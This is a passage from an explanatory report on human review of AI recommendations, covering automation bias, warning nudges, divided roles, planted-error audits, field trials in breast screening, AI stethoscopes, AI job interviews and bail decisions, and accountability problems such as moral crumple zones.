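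The trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a warning of this kind. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. The treatment group received two nudges. The first told them how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark. The second showed them, for each case, the average rating that three language models from different families gave the recommendation, as a number and a traffic light. Physicians who received the nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

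This is good evidence that a warning can help, but the trial tested both cues together, so we can't tell which one mattered. Errors were also far more common than they would be in most clinics, which makes a warning more likely to be right. Suppose a red light appears for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If 50 of 100 recommendations are wrong, 45 get a red light, and 40 of those (89%) are wrong. If only 10 are wrong, 17 get a red light, and 8 of those (47%) are wrong. Physicians would soon notice that most red lights were false alarms, and might start to ignore them.

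The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for other models to catch, because no model had made them naturally. Language models are trained on much of the same material, so other models may miss a mistake that ChatGPT makes on its own.

A physician who sees a warning must still find the right answer. In an earlier experiment, workers who judged flagged hotel reviews failed to do so even with only two options. A hospital that can reliably detect doubtful recommendations could also use that ability to decide who gets the case, and never show the doubtful recommendation.

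### Separate roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, who develops medical AI at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a physician-scientist at Scripps Research, made a broader proposal in a 2025 editorial in the journal Radiology. Rajpurkar's team had run the chest X-ray experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' accuracy on average. He and Topol concluded that hospitals should stop asking radiologists and AI to share each decision. According to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, they want to give each side "complementary yet separate responsibilities". *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes three ways to do this:

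- The AI goes first, for example by preparing the patient's history from health records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- The radiologist goes first and interprets the scan, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- The hospital divides the cases, so that the AI handles some alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest.

A hospital could use different arrangements at different times. For example, a trauma centre might have the AI read overnight chest X-rays first, but have the doctor read first when teaching junior staff.

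Dividing the cases between the AI and people, known as selective automation, has the strongest support. In the fact-checking experiment, it did better than giving people advice on every case. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a more detailed version that Rajpurkar has since described, in which the AI reads the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they are unsure. Showing the output only then depends on clinicians knowing when they need help. People in the fact-checking experiment were often wrong when they felt certain, so some would never ask for the advice they needed.

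Dividing a case into stages does not fully separate the AI's role from the radiologist's. If an AI chooses which parts of a patient's history the radiologist reads, it can influence the diagnosis without suggesting one. In the coin-flip trial, the AI agent had the most influence on the early steps of the analysis. Rajpurkar and Topol accept that this division of work isn't ready for wide use. AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* reports their view that AI must first become much better at managing the context of a case.

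Other radiologists object to letting an AI clear any case alone. In 2020 the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to delay approving such systems, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*. They argued that algorithms often performed poorly on varied groups of patients, and that nobody had good criteria for showing that a system would work at a new hospital. AI has improved greatly since then, but each hospital still needs evidence from its own scanners and patients.

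*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* argues that a radiologist must have final supervision, both for patient safety and because someone must carry legal liability. The review also raises the problem of training. If an AI moves urgent scans to the top of the list, a trainee already knows that something is wrong and never practises reading the scan without that hint. Removing the normal scans could also harm training, because trainees would see too few to learn how much healthy people vary.

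Some of these objections are easier to answer than others. A hospital can test the AI to address doubts about its accuracy, and can set aside some cases for trainees to read unaided. The demand for final supervision is harder to meet, because a radiologist who has to approve every cleared scan is sharing each case with the AI again. The legal scholar Nicholson Price would drop this demand. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he wants regulators to test how medical AI performs with minimal supervision, and experts to audit random samples of its work afterwards. He argues that if AI depends on overextended clinicians, it can't reach the patients who have too few of them. *From digital servitude to AI residents* (Zhai, 2026) proposes a compromise in which an AI agent prepares routine, low-risk work for a clinician to review, and the system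 deliberately slows the clinician down at high-risk steps.

One design for breast screening saves work without letting the AI overrule a radiologist. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a simulation described in the same review, the AI replaced the second radiologist only when it agreed with the first. Across more than 280,000 past examinations, this removed up to 87% of second readings and kept screening performance steady. But if the AI makes the same mistake as the first radiologist, no second radiologist reads the scan and has a chance to catch it. Trials on real patients test such designs better than simulations can.

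### Feedback and planted errors

Evaluators can learn when to trust an AI only if they find out when it was wrong. In the reanalysis of the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations were associated with a loss when participants received no feedback and a possible gain when they did. The experiments by Bansal and colleagues fit this pattern. Participants learned the right answer after every question, and they beat both the AI and unaided people on all three tasks. But the experiments also used an AI matched to the participants' ability, so feedback may not be the reason they did better.

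Few evaluators get feedback that quickly. An organisation can provide quick feedback by planting cases with known answers among the real ones. To test human oversight, Neely recommends putting known errors into reviewers' work, measuring how many they catch, and setting thresholds at which the machine must hand over the decision. Telling reviewers afterwards what they missed would also train them.

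Planting errors in an AI's suggestions can reveal overreliance that ordinary records don't show. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. A hospital that only counted how often its radiologists agreed with the AI could have mistaken this overreliance for good teamwork.

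Measuring a reviewer's catch rate precisely takes many planted errors. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 has a catch rate of 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 92%. With 160 out of 200, it runs from about 74% to 85%. Most organisations will therefore be able to measure a whole team's catch rate more precisely than one reviewer's. They also need to count how often reviewers reject correct output, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted error.

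A good result on planted cases may overstate how well reviewers catch real errors. Planting errors makes errors more common, so reviewers may pay more attention than usual. They will also catch more errors if the planted ones are more obvious than real ones. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, warn against relying on clinicians' watchfulness to keep AI safe. An organisation can use planted cases to measure watchfulness, but someone still has to act on a poor result.

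### What the work is like after three months

Most experiments on design features last an hour or less, but real reviewers do the job for months. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The course gave its 159 students an AI assistant to help with exercises. Besides teaching, each tutor had to read at least five of the assistant's conversations a week and comment on how it should have behaved. The students had 2,493 exchanges with the assistant, far more than the tutors could have checked as they happened.

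The tutors found the work manageable but repetitive, and they didn't know whether their work made any difference. Their doubt was reasonable, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of their comments before using them, and the team changed the assistant's instructions only once. The tutors also lacked a common standard. One tutor realised that they had treated the same behaviour as a problem in one conversation and as the opposite in another.

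After two months the researchers improved the software so that tutors could choose conversations by features such as length, save them for later, share them with one another, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. Tutors most valued choosing and sharing conversations, but they remained unsure whether their work mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that better software can't resolve that doubt if nobody acts on what reviewers report. Software also can't set the standard for how the assistant should behave. Someone in charge has to decide that before anyone can plant an error or tell whether a tutor has caught one.

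The study measured the tutors' experience, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they found. Some popular features could make checking worse. For example, tutors who pick the most interesting conversations will enjoy the work more, but their sample will no longer show how often the assistant fails in ordinary ones. An organisation could avoid this by assigning some conversations at random and letting reviewers choose the rest.

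People may also use a decision aid less over time, which a one-hour trial would not show. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), teaching assistants could use AI drafts when they wrote feedback on students' homework. On all four assignments, they gave more feedback with the drafts than without them, but the share of their feedback that used a draft fell from 60% to 34% over the semester.

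### The features compared

| Feature | Intended effect | Best evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator judges before seeing the AI | Keeps the two judgements independent | Everett and colleagues: 82%, against 85% with the AI first, no clear difference | The AI drifts towards the evaluator's answer if it sees it |
| Forced commitment or pause | Makes people question bad advice | Buçinca and colleagues: 27% right when the AI was wrong, against 8% | No overall gain, and no benefit in the heart-sound experiment |
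| Explanation | Reveals faulty reasoning | Spitzer and colleagues: step-by-step reasoning added 7.2 points to a diagnosis alone | Can make wrong advice more persuasive |
| Warning on each case | Directs attention to doubtful advice | Trial with 72 physicians: +7.6 points from two cues together | False alarms multiply when the AI is rarely wrong |
| Separate roles | Stops people misusing shared advice | Fact-checking experiment: 74.9%, against 72.3% when people decided every case with advice | Nobody catches the AI's confident errors, and trainees lose practice |
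| Feedback on outcomes | Teaches people when to trust the AI | Reanalysis of 74 papers: a possible gain with feedback and explanations | Outcomes often arrive late or never |
| Planted errors | Measures how many mistakes reviewers catch | Mammogram experiment: exposed a fall from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers | Reviewers may catch fewer real errors than planted ones |
| Better review software | Keeps reviewers engaged | Faas and colleagues: eight tutors valued choosing and sharing conversations | Can't supply a standard or make anyone act on the reviews |

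## What have trials in hospitals, recruitment and courts found?

Trials in working organisations include conditions that short experiments leave out, such as queues, awkward software and staff who ignore a tool. But organisations only test arrangements they are willing to use, and nearly all the trials kept a person in charge of the final decision. The trials therefore give better evidence about whether an AI helped people than about whether it could have replaced them.

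### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

The MASAI trial tested whether an AI could choose which mammograms in Swedish breast screening needed the usual second reader. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists decided which women to recall for more tests.

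*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Radiologists with the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and did 44% less reading. If only one radiologist had read each scan, reading would have fallen by 50%, so about one scan in eight must have had a second reader.

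Some tumours would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers isn't always an improvement. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In the table, sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

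| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with the AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers set out to show that the AI arrangement was no more than 20% worse, and the result narrowly met that limit. The headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* includes the phrase "fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower (82 against 93), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

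The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mostly from about 75 additional cancers found at screening rather than from the 11 fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity would have risen to about 78.5% even if interval cancers had not fallen. If many of the 75 were harmless, the rise overstates the benefit of the AI. The European panel thinks this unlikely, since most of the additional tumours were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds could provide a better test, because finding dangerous cancers early should leave fewer to find later.

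The AI in MASAI both divided the work and assisted the radiologists, and the trial did not test the two separately. But dividing the work can't easily explain why more cancers were detected. Under standard reading, every scan already had two readers, and the AI's risk scores only reduced that number. The assistance probably helped radiologists detect the additional cancers, through the marks on the scan or the knowledge that it had scored 10. Radiologists may also have looked at each scan more carefully because they had fewer to read.

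Germany's PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, let radiologists choose whether to read a scan with AI software. The software labelled some scans as clearly normal and alerted radiologists when they had cleared a scan it rated highly suspicious. The cancer detection rate was about 18% higher with AI, and the share of recalled women who had cancer was about 20% higher. These results agree with MASAI's, but PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists may have used the software on different kinds of scan from those they read without it, and statistical adjustment can only account for recorded differences.

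*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a third design, used in the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. A high AI score then sent the scan to a meeting of radiologists even if both readers had cleared it. The AI could not influence the first two readings, but this design saves less work than MASAI's because it adds a reader.

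### An AI stethoscope in general practice

In the TRICORDER trial, British family doctors often didn't use the AI at all. The trial gave them a stethoscope that records a patient's heart for 15 seconds and reports whether three algorithms detect weak pumping, an irregular rhythm or valve disease. Doctors made every diagnosis, and the protocol let them use the device at their own discretion.

*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) compared 96 practices that received stethoscopes and training with 109 that carried on as usual. The researchers randomised whole practices, so the trial measured the effect of making the stethoscope available. After 12 months, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in practices given the stethoscopes was 0.94 times that in the other practices (95% interval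 0.86 to 1.02), so the stethoscope had not detectably increased diagnoses.

The 972 clinicians who used the device recorded 12,725 examinations, or about 13 each. The practices had almost 702,000 registered patients, so clinicians used the device on fewer than 2% of them. If the examined patients had average risk and the device doubled their chance of a diagnosis, total diagnoses would have risen by less than 2%, which the trial could not have distinguished from no effect. The main outcome also included every type of heart failure, whereas the relevant algorithm screened only for the type in which the heart pumps weakly.

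Use of the device fell over time in some practices because it added steps to appointments and did not work well with electronic records, TRICORDER co-author Mihir Kelshiker explains in Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*. Medcalf also reports that patients examined with the device had almost twice as many new heart failure diagnoses as other patients. This is weak evidence that the device works, because doctors were probably more likely to use it on patients who were already breathless. A trial that randomised patients within an appointment could measure the device's effect on diagnosis. TRICORDER instead measured the effect of supplying the device to a health service, and found very little benefit.

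### Job interviews by a voice agent

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports an experiment in which an AI voice agent conducted job interviews for PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer service workers in the Philippines for large companies abroad. Of 70,884 applications, 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an interview with the AI, 13,557 to one with a human recruiter and 13,396 to a choice between the two. In all three groups, a human recruiter, not the AI, evaluated the interview alongside the applicant's scores on a standardised test and decided whether to offer a job.

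The table shows outcomes per 1,000 applicants whom the researchers assigned to a person or to the AI, using figures from the August 2025 version of Jabarian and Henkel (2025).

| Per 1,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87 | 97 | +12% |
| Accepted it | 81 | 90 | +10% |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 | +18% |
| Still employed after a month | 46 | 54 | +17% |

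The AI interviews seem to have helped recruiters choose people who would turn up. If recruiters had made more offers simply by lowering their standards, the additional recruits should have been less likely than usual to start and stay. At the rates for human interviews, ten more offers would lead to six or seven more people starting and five or six staying for a month. In fact, about ten more started and about eight more stayed. According to the 2026 version, the people hired were also no less productive.

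AI interviews made people who accepted a job offer more likely to start work, but did not make those who started stay longer. In the 2025 paper, people interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to stay for at least 30 days, counting everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started. Among those who did start, 82% in both groups were still there after a month. Some accounts suggest that new employees did stay longer. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, for example, applies the 6% only to people who started work.

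Recruiters may have chosen better because the AI gave them more consistent evidence to judge. The AI and the recruiters followed the same interview guide of up to 14 topics, but half of the AI's interviews covered at least ten, compared with a quarter of the recruiters'. Jabarian and Henkel describe the AI's advantage as "controlled variance", meaning it interviewed applicants more consistently but still responded to what each one said. The AI interview may also have improved selection by putting off less committed applicants. About 5% of those interviewed by the AI ended the call because they did not want to talk to a machine, and technical failures spoiled another 7% of the interviews.

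Recruiters gave less weight to an interview when the AI had conducted it. An interview score one standard deviation above average raised an applicant's chance of an offer by about 10 percentage points when the recruiter had held the interview, and by about 7 when the AI had. After AI interviews, recruiters relied somewhat more on the language test. They may have been right to do so, or they may have overrated their own impressions, as advice-takers do in laboratory experiments. The experiment did not measure how well each kind of interview score predicted success for individual applicants, so the results don't show which explanation is correct.

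With the AI, applicants also got interviews sooner but waited longer for offers. Among people who applied remotely and went on to start a job, the typical wait for an interview fell from 0.51 days to 0.32. But the typical time between interview and offer rose from 2.58 days to 6.69, and the whole process took 22 days instead of 19. These figures measure elapsed time, so they don't show how long recruiters spent on each review. A recruiter who has just held an interview can judge it immediately, whereas one who receives the AI's recording has to find time to go through it. If applicants apply to several employers at once, a firm could lose some of them during a four-day delay.

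Savings on the interviews depend on local wages. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs about $2.48 in the Philippines and an AI interview $1.30, so a firm that spent $10,000 on setting up the AI would recover the money after 8,475 interviews. At their highest assumed price for an AI interview, $3.03, the firm would never recover it. These estimates exclude recruiters' review time. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended and renewed a research partnership with it.

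The experiment shows that an organisation can automate interviews and keep people as evaluators, since recruiters made every offer. It doesn't show whether the recruiters made better decisions than the AI could have made from the same interviews and test scores.

### Who reads an interview better?

Two other hiring studies tested an AI that both conducts and evaluates the interview. The first, *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), tested giving that evaluation to recruiters. The researchers worked with micro1, a recruitment platform that employs two of them. They advertised four technical jobs, and 1,108 applicants completed a 30- to 40-minute AI interview. They then randomised whether the recruiter shortlisting each applicant saw only the résumé and an automated résumé score, or also the AI's report, which graded each skill. A hiring manager who did not know about the reports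 interviewed everyone on the shortlists and decided who passed.

Of the applicants shortlisted with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. The estimated gain was 17.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 34, so the report probably helped, but its effect could be small. The report seems to have provided information that a résumé lacks. In a second experiment, about a fifth of the applicants who completed the interview had listed a required skill that the AI graded at the lowest level. An independent expert who checked 60 recorded interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's judgements about whether a skill was present.

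The second experiment made the AI interview part of a normal application process for 34,493 people. The pass rate rose by a similar 20 percentage points, although the interval includes zero. Only about a quarter of invited applicants completed the interview, so an employer would have to weigh better choices among those who stayed against the loss of the rest. Neither experiment followed the successful candidates into the job.

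In the second study, a Monash University working paper titled *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) had an AI and recruiters evaluate applicants separately. The researchers advertised technology jobs in the United States and randomised how more than 3,000 applicants were interviewed. Four professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI then scored the same 1,019 recorded interviews. About a year later, the researchers checked LinkedIn to see whether applicants had found a new job, were employed or held a senior position. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as predictive of these outcomes as the recruiters' scores.

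The AI was trained on more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts. Like Goldberg's equations, which imitated psychologists and outperformed them, it may have benefited from applying expert judgement more consistently than experts do. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and their first impression of an applicant influenced how they scored later answers. They also gave most applicants similar marks, which made it harder to tell strong ones from weak ones. The AI used only a transcript, without any information the recruiters got from hearing or seeing the applicant.

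Finding a job somewhere doesn't show that an applicant would have done this job well. This measure may even favour the AI unfairly. Most Fortune 100 companies use the tool, so an applicant whose answers suit it may be hired elsewhere partly because another employer used the same scores. Recruiters in the study never saw the AI's evaluation, so its results favour the AI over recruiters working alone, but they don't show whether recruiters who had the scores would have done better or worse than the AI.

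This study randomised the interview format, and that result was less favourable to automation. When applicants only had to confirm their interest, 85% continued, compared with 68% when the next step was a live online interview and 40% when it was a recorded one. Telling applicants that an AI would score the recording made little further difference. An employer could therefore have an AI score live interviews and keep many of the applicants who would refuse a recorded one.

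### Bail decisions in Dane County and New York

The Dane County trial randomised whether a judge saw an algorithm's advice on bail. At a first hearing, the judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and eight factors about criminal history, predicts whether the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turns these predictions into a recommendation for or against cash bail.

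Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as an error if the judge imposed cash bail on someone who would have behaved well without it, or released someone who then missed court or was charged with a crime. Judges went against the recommendation in about 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation made judges agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but there was no detectable change in their error rate.

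The score's recommendations would have done worse than the judge if the court had followed them automatically, mainly because they would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. A large language model the researchers tested also did worse. No court followed either in the trial, so these comparisons depend on the upper and lower bounds described earlier. The comparisons also come from interim data in one county.

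An influential simulation had suggested the opposite. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on past bail cases from New York City and calculated what would have happened if it had made the decisions. The algorithm would have reduced crime considerably without jailing more people, or jailed far fewer people without increasing crime. Both studies may be right, because they compared different things.

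The New York algorithm, a machine-learning model, could find complicated patterns in a very large set of local cases, while the Dane County score adds up a handful of factors in the same way everywhere. New York judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, the main outcome the algorithm predicted, but the Dane County analysis also counted new crimes. The choice in New York was between release and jail, whereas a Dane County defendant given cash bail may pay it and go home.

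The studies also used different thresholds for release. Kleinberg and colleagues could adjust the algorithm to release as many people as the judges did, while the Dane County formula had a fixed cut-off that was stricter than the judge was. To see how much this can matter, suppose 20 of 100 defendants would miss court or commit a crime if released.

| Who decides | Receive cash bail | Of these, needed it | Unnecessary bail | Wrongly released | Errors |
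|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Score with a strict cut-off | 40 | 14 | 26 | 6 | 32 |
| Same score, matched to the judge | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The score ranks defendants better than the judge does, but it makes more errors when its cut-off is too strict. A court that considered wrongful release much worse than unnecessary bail might still prefer the strict cut-off. The Dane County result is therefore stronger evidence against automatically following the score's recommendation than against the score's ability to rank defendants by risk.

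The simulation had to infer how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, partly by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. That works only if both kinds of judge see similar defendants and the algorithm's predictions aren't distorted by things the judges knew but the records left out. The Dane County trial used randomisation instead, so it didn't need these assumptions. But no judge saw the simulation's predictions. Even if the algorithm was as good as it seemed, judges who received its predictions as advice might have gained very little, as the overrides studied elsewhere suggest.

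### Sharing each decision or dividing the work

The table sets out what each study compared and what it left out.

| Study | What the AI did | Who decided | Result | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Chose the number of readers and marked scans | Radiologists | 29% more cancers found, 44% less reading | AI alone |
| PRAIM (not randomised) | Labelled normal scans and queried some clearances | Radiologists | About 18% more cancers found | AI alone |
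| Stethoscope trial | Flagged possible heart disease | Family doctors | No more heart failure diagnoses | AI alone |
| Voice interviews | Held the interview | Recruiters | 12% more offers, 17% more people employed after a month | AI deciding on offers |
| Interview reports | Held and graded the interview | Recruiters, then a hiring manager | 46% passed the final interview, against 29% | AI alone |
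| Monash experiment | Scored interviews | AI and recruiters scored separately | AI scores at least twice as predictive | Recruiters with AI |
| Dane County | Recommended for or against cash bail | A judge | No change in errors, score alone worse | AI alone, except through bounds |
| New York simulation | Predicted risk | The algorithm, on paper | Better than judges | Judges with AI |

Dividing the work between people and AI clearly saved labour in MASAI, and at PSG it moved interviewing from people to a machine. The gains in accuracy are harder to attribute to this division. The additional cancers found in MASAI probably came from AI assistance, and the recruiters who had interview reports were sharing the decision with an AI in the usual way.

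A better explanation may be whether the AI gave evaluators new information. The voice agent asked about topics that recruiters skipped, and the interviews behind the reports tested skills that applicants only claim on a résumé. The Dane County score, which made no difference, summarised a criminal record that the judge could probably see already. This fits the theory that advice helps when it contains information the evaluator lacks. The stethoscope also offered new information, but only to doctors who used it. However, these are only a few trials in very different settings, and readers could find other patterns in them just as easily.

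The trials provide much less evidence about full automation. MASAI, the stethoscope trial and both experiments with recruiters had no group in which the AI decided alone, so we can't tell from them whether involving people gave better results than AI alone. In August 2026, four writers argued in the medical journal JAMA that AI alone may soon treat some patients better than doctors who use AI. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they accept that most of the supporting evidence comes from simulated cases. One of the four runs a health AI company, and another invests in that company and in OpenAI.

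One randomised trial comes close to automation. Patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI typically reached the right dose in 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under a doctor's care. The AI's advantage may be availability more than judgement, since it can adjust a dose far more often than a doctor can see a patient. That would still benefit patients. But the trial can't compare automation with assistance, because it had no group of doctors who used the same AI.

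Existing data allow a rough estimate of what selective automation would do in breast screening. If the AI in the MASAI trial had cleared every scan it scored 1 to 9, and radiologists had read only those it scored 10, reading would have fallen by almost 90% instead of 44%. In a set of past examinations, the same version of the AI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. If the same share held in the trial, automatic clearing would have missed about 0.8 of the 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women. That would leave 5.6, which is still more than the 5.0 that two radiologists found without AI.

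The result is less favourable when measured by interval cancers. If all the missed cancers appeared before the next screening, the interval rate would rise from 1.55 per 1,000 to about 2.4, compared with 1.76 under standard reading. That is outside the 20% margin the researchers had set. A newer version of the AI gave 93.5% of the cancers a score of 10, which would bring the rate down to about 2.0, just inside the margin. The same arrangement can therefore look better or worse than two radiologists depending on which cancers a screening programme counts. These rates are estimates, and only a trial that lets the AI clear scans could measure them.

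## Does a human reviewer make an automated assessment accountable?

An organisation may keep a reviewer for accountability, even if the reviewer doesn't make its decisions more accurate. Accountability can mean that someone can explain a decision, can change it, or will answer for it if it turns out badly. A family doctor who diagnoses a patient unaided usually does all three, but automation can easily separate them.

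An officer who confirms 170 of an AI's proposed rejections in an hour has about 21 seconds for each application. In that time, the officer can't explain most of the rejections or find the ones that are wrong. But the officer's name is on all of them, so an angry applicant can blame the officer.

### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

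One of Elish's cases is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Investigators found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the emergency braking Volvo had built into the car, which would probably have stopped it in time, was switched off while Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

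Police concluded that the driver had probably been streaming a television show, so she bore some of the blame. But she couldn't have explained what the software was doing, and she could have prevented the crash only by spotting a danger that it hadn't reported. Bainbridge had pointed out 35 years earlier that people are bad at this kind of monitoring. Uber's engineers and managers had designed the job and switched off the automatic emergency braking, yet only the driver was prosecuted over the death.

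Elish shows how rules can produce the same result in aviation. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for a flight, however much of it the autopilot controls. An autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so officially only the pilot can have failed.

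Operators don't always take the blame when an automated system fails. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the story broke. Someone who reviews an AI's recommendations is easier to blame, because the reviewer could in principle have rejected any of them.

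Observers also tend to overestimate what the person contributed. *Judging one's own or another person's responsibility in interaction* (2022) concludes that when a system is much more capable than its users, the users may correctly feel that they add little. Managers may still hold them responsible for a bad outcome even when they were right to trust the system. Avery (2022), in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, likewise describes a bias against the human after a joint failure. Woods (2022), in *Robophobia*, argues that people are biased against machines and so reject useful ones. Both could be right, because distrust of machines may lead an organisation to add a human reviewer, who is then blamed when something goes wrong.

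### Does having to answer for a decision improve it?

Making reviewers answerable might still be worthwhile if it made them more careful, and there is plenty of room for improvement. Skitka's *Automation* reports a study of 80 students who flew a simulated aircraft. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that their other instruments were always right. Yet when the aid contradicted the instruments, they followed it an average of 3.92 times out of 6. The aid also failed to announce six other events, of which they missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for students who had no aid.

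The students underestimated the aid, judging its instructions to be right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They gave more correct responses overall than the students without an aid, because the aid was usually right. But giving the aided students independent, perfectly reliable information did not make them use it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then tested whether accountability would help, in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result from a simulated military task with 52 students. Those whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, unless the researchers had made them accountable.

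This effect was harder to produce in professionals. *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports that making airline pilots accountable in a flight simulator did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place. Pilots are already responsible for the lives of everyone on board, so an experimenter can't add much accountability. The same may be true of judges and doctors.

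Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the wider research and found that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. People think most carefully when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that people at work usually do know who will judge them, so they can choose whatever that person wants to hear. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with advertising agency staff in which accountability could lead people to emphasise information that was acceptable to those they answered to, even if it wasn't the most accurate. A reviewer whose manager wants the queue cleared may therefore feel very accountable and still approve everything.

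It also matters whether people answer for the process or the outcome. A judge who releases ten defendants, each with a 10% risk of reoffending, should expect one of them to reoffend. If the judge must answer for that outcome, the safest course is to release fewer people. Answering for the process instead means justifying the 10% estimate and the decision to accept that risk.

Laboratory research has mostly favoured process accountability, but Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, warn that it has blind spots. In a long forecasting tournament, reported in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, forecasters held accountable for outcomes were more accurate than those held accountable for how they reasoned, and the gap grew over time. Process accountability made people better at sharing what they knew, and combining the two kinds of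 accountability gave better accuracy than process accountability alone.

The forecasters could adjust because they regularly learned what had happened. Recruiters and grant reviewers rarely learn how their decisions turned out, so their employers will usually have to evaluate how they make those decisions, and also consider outcomes when they are known.

### Graders who think an AI gave the mark

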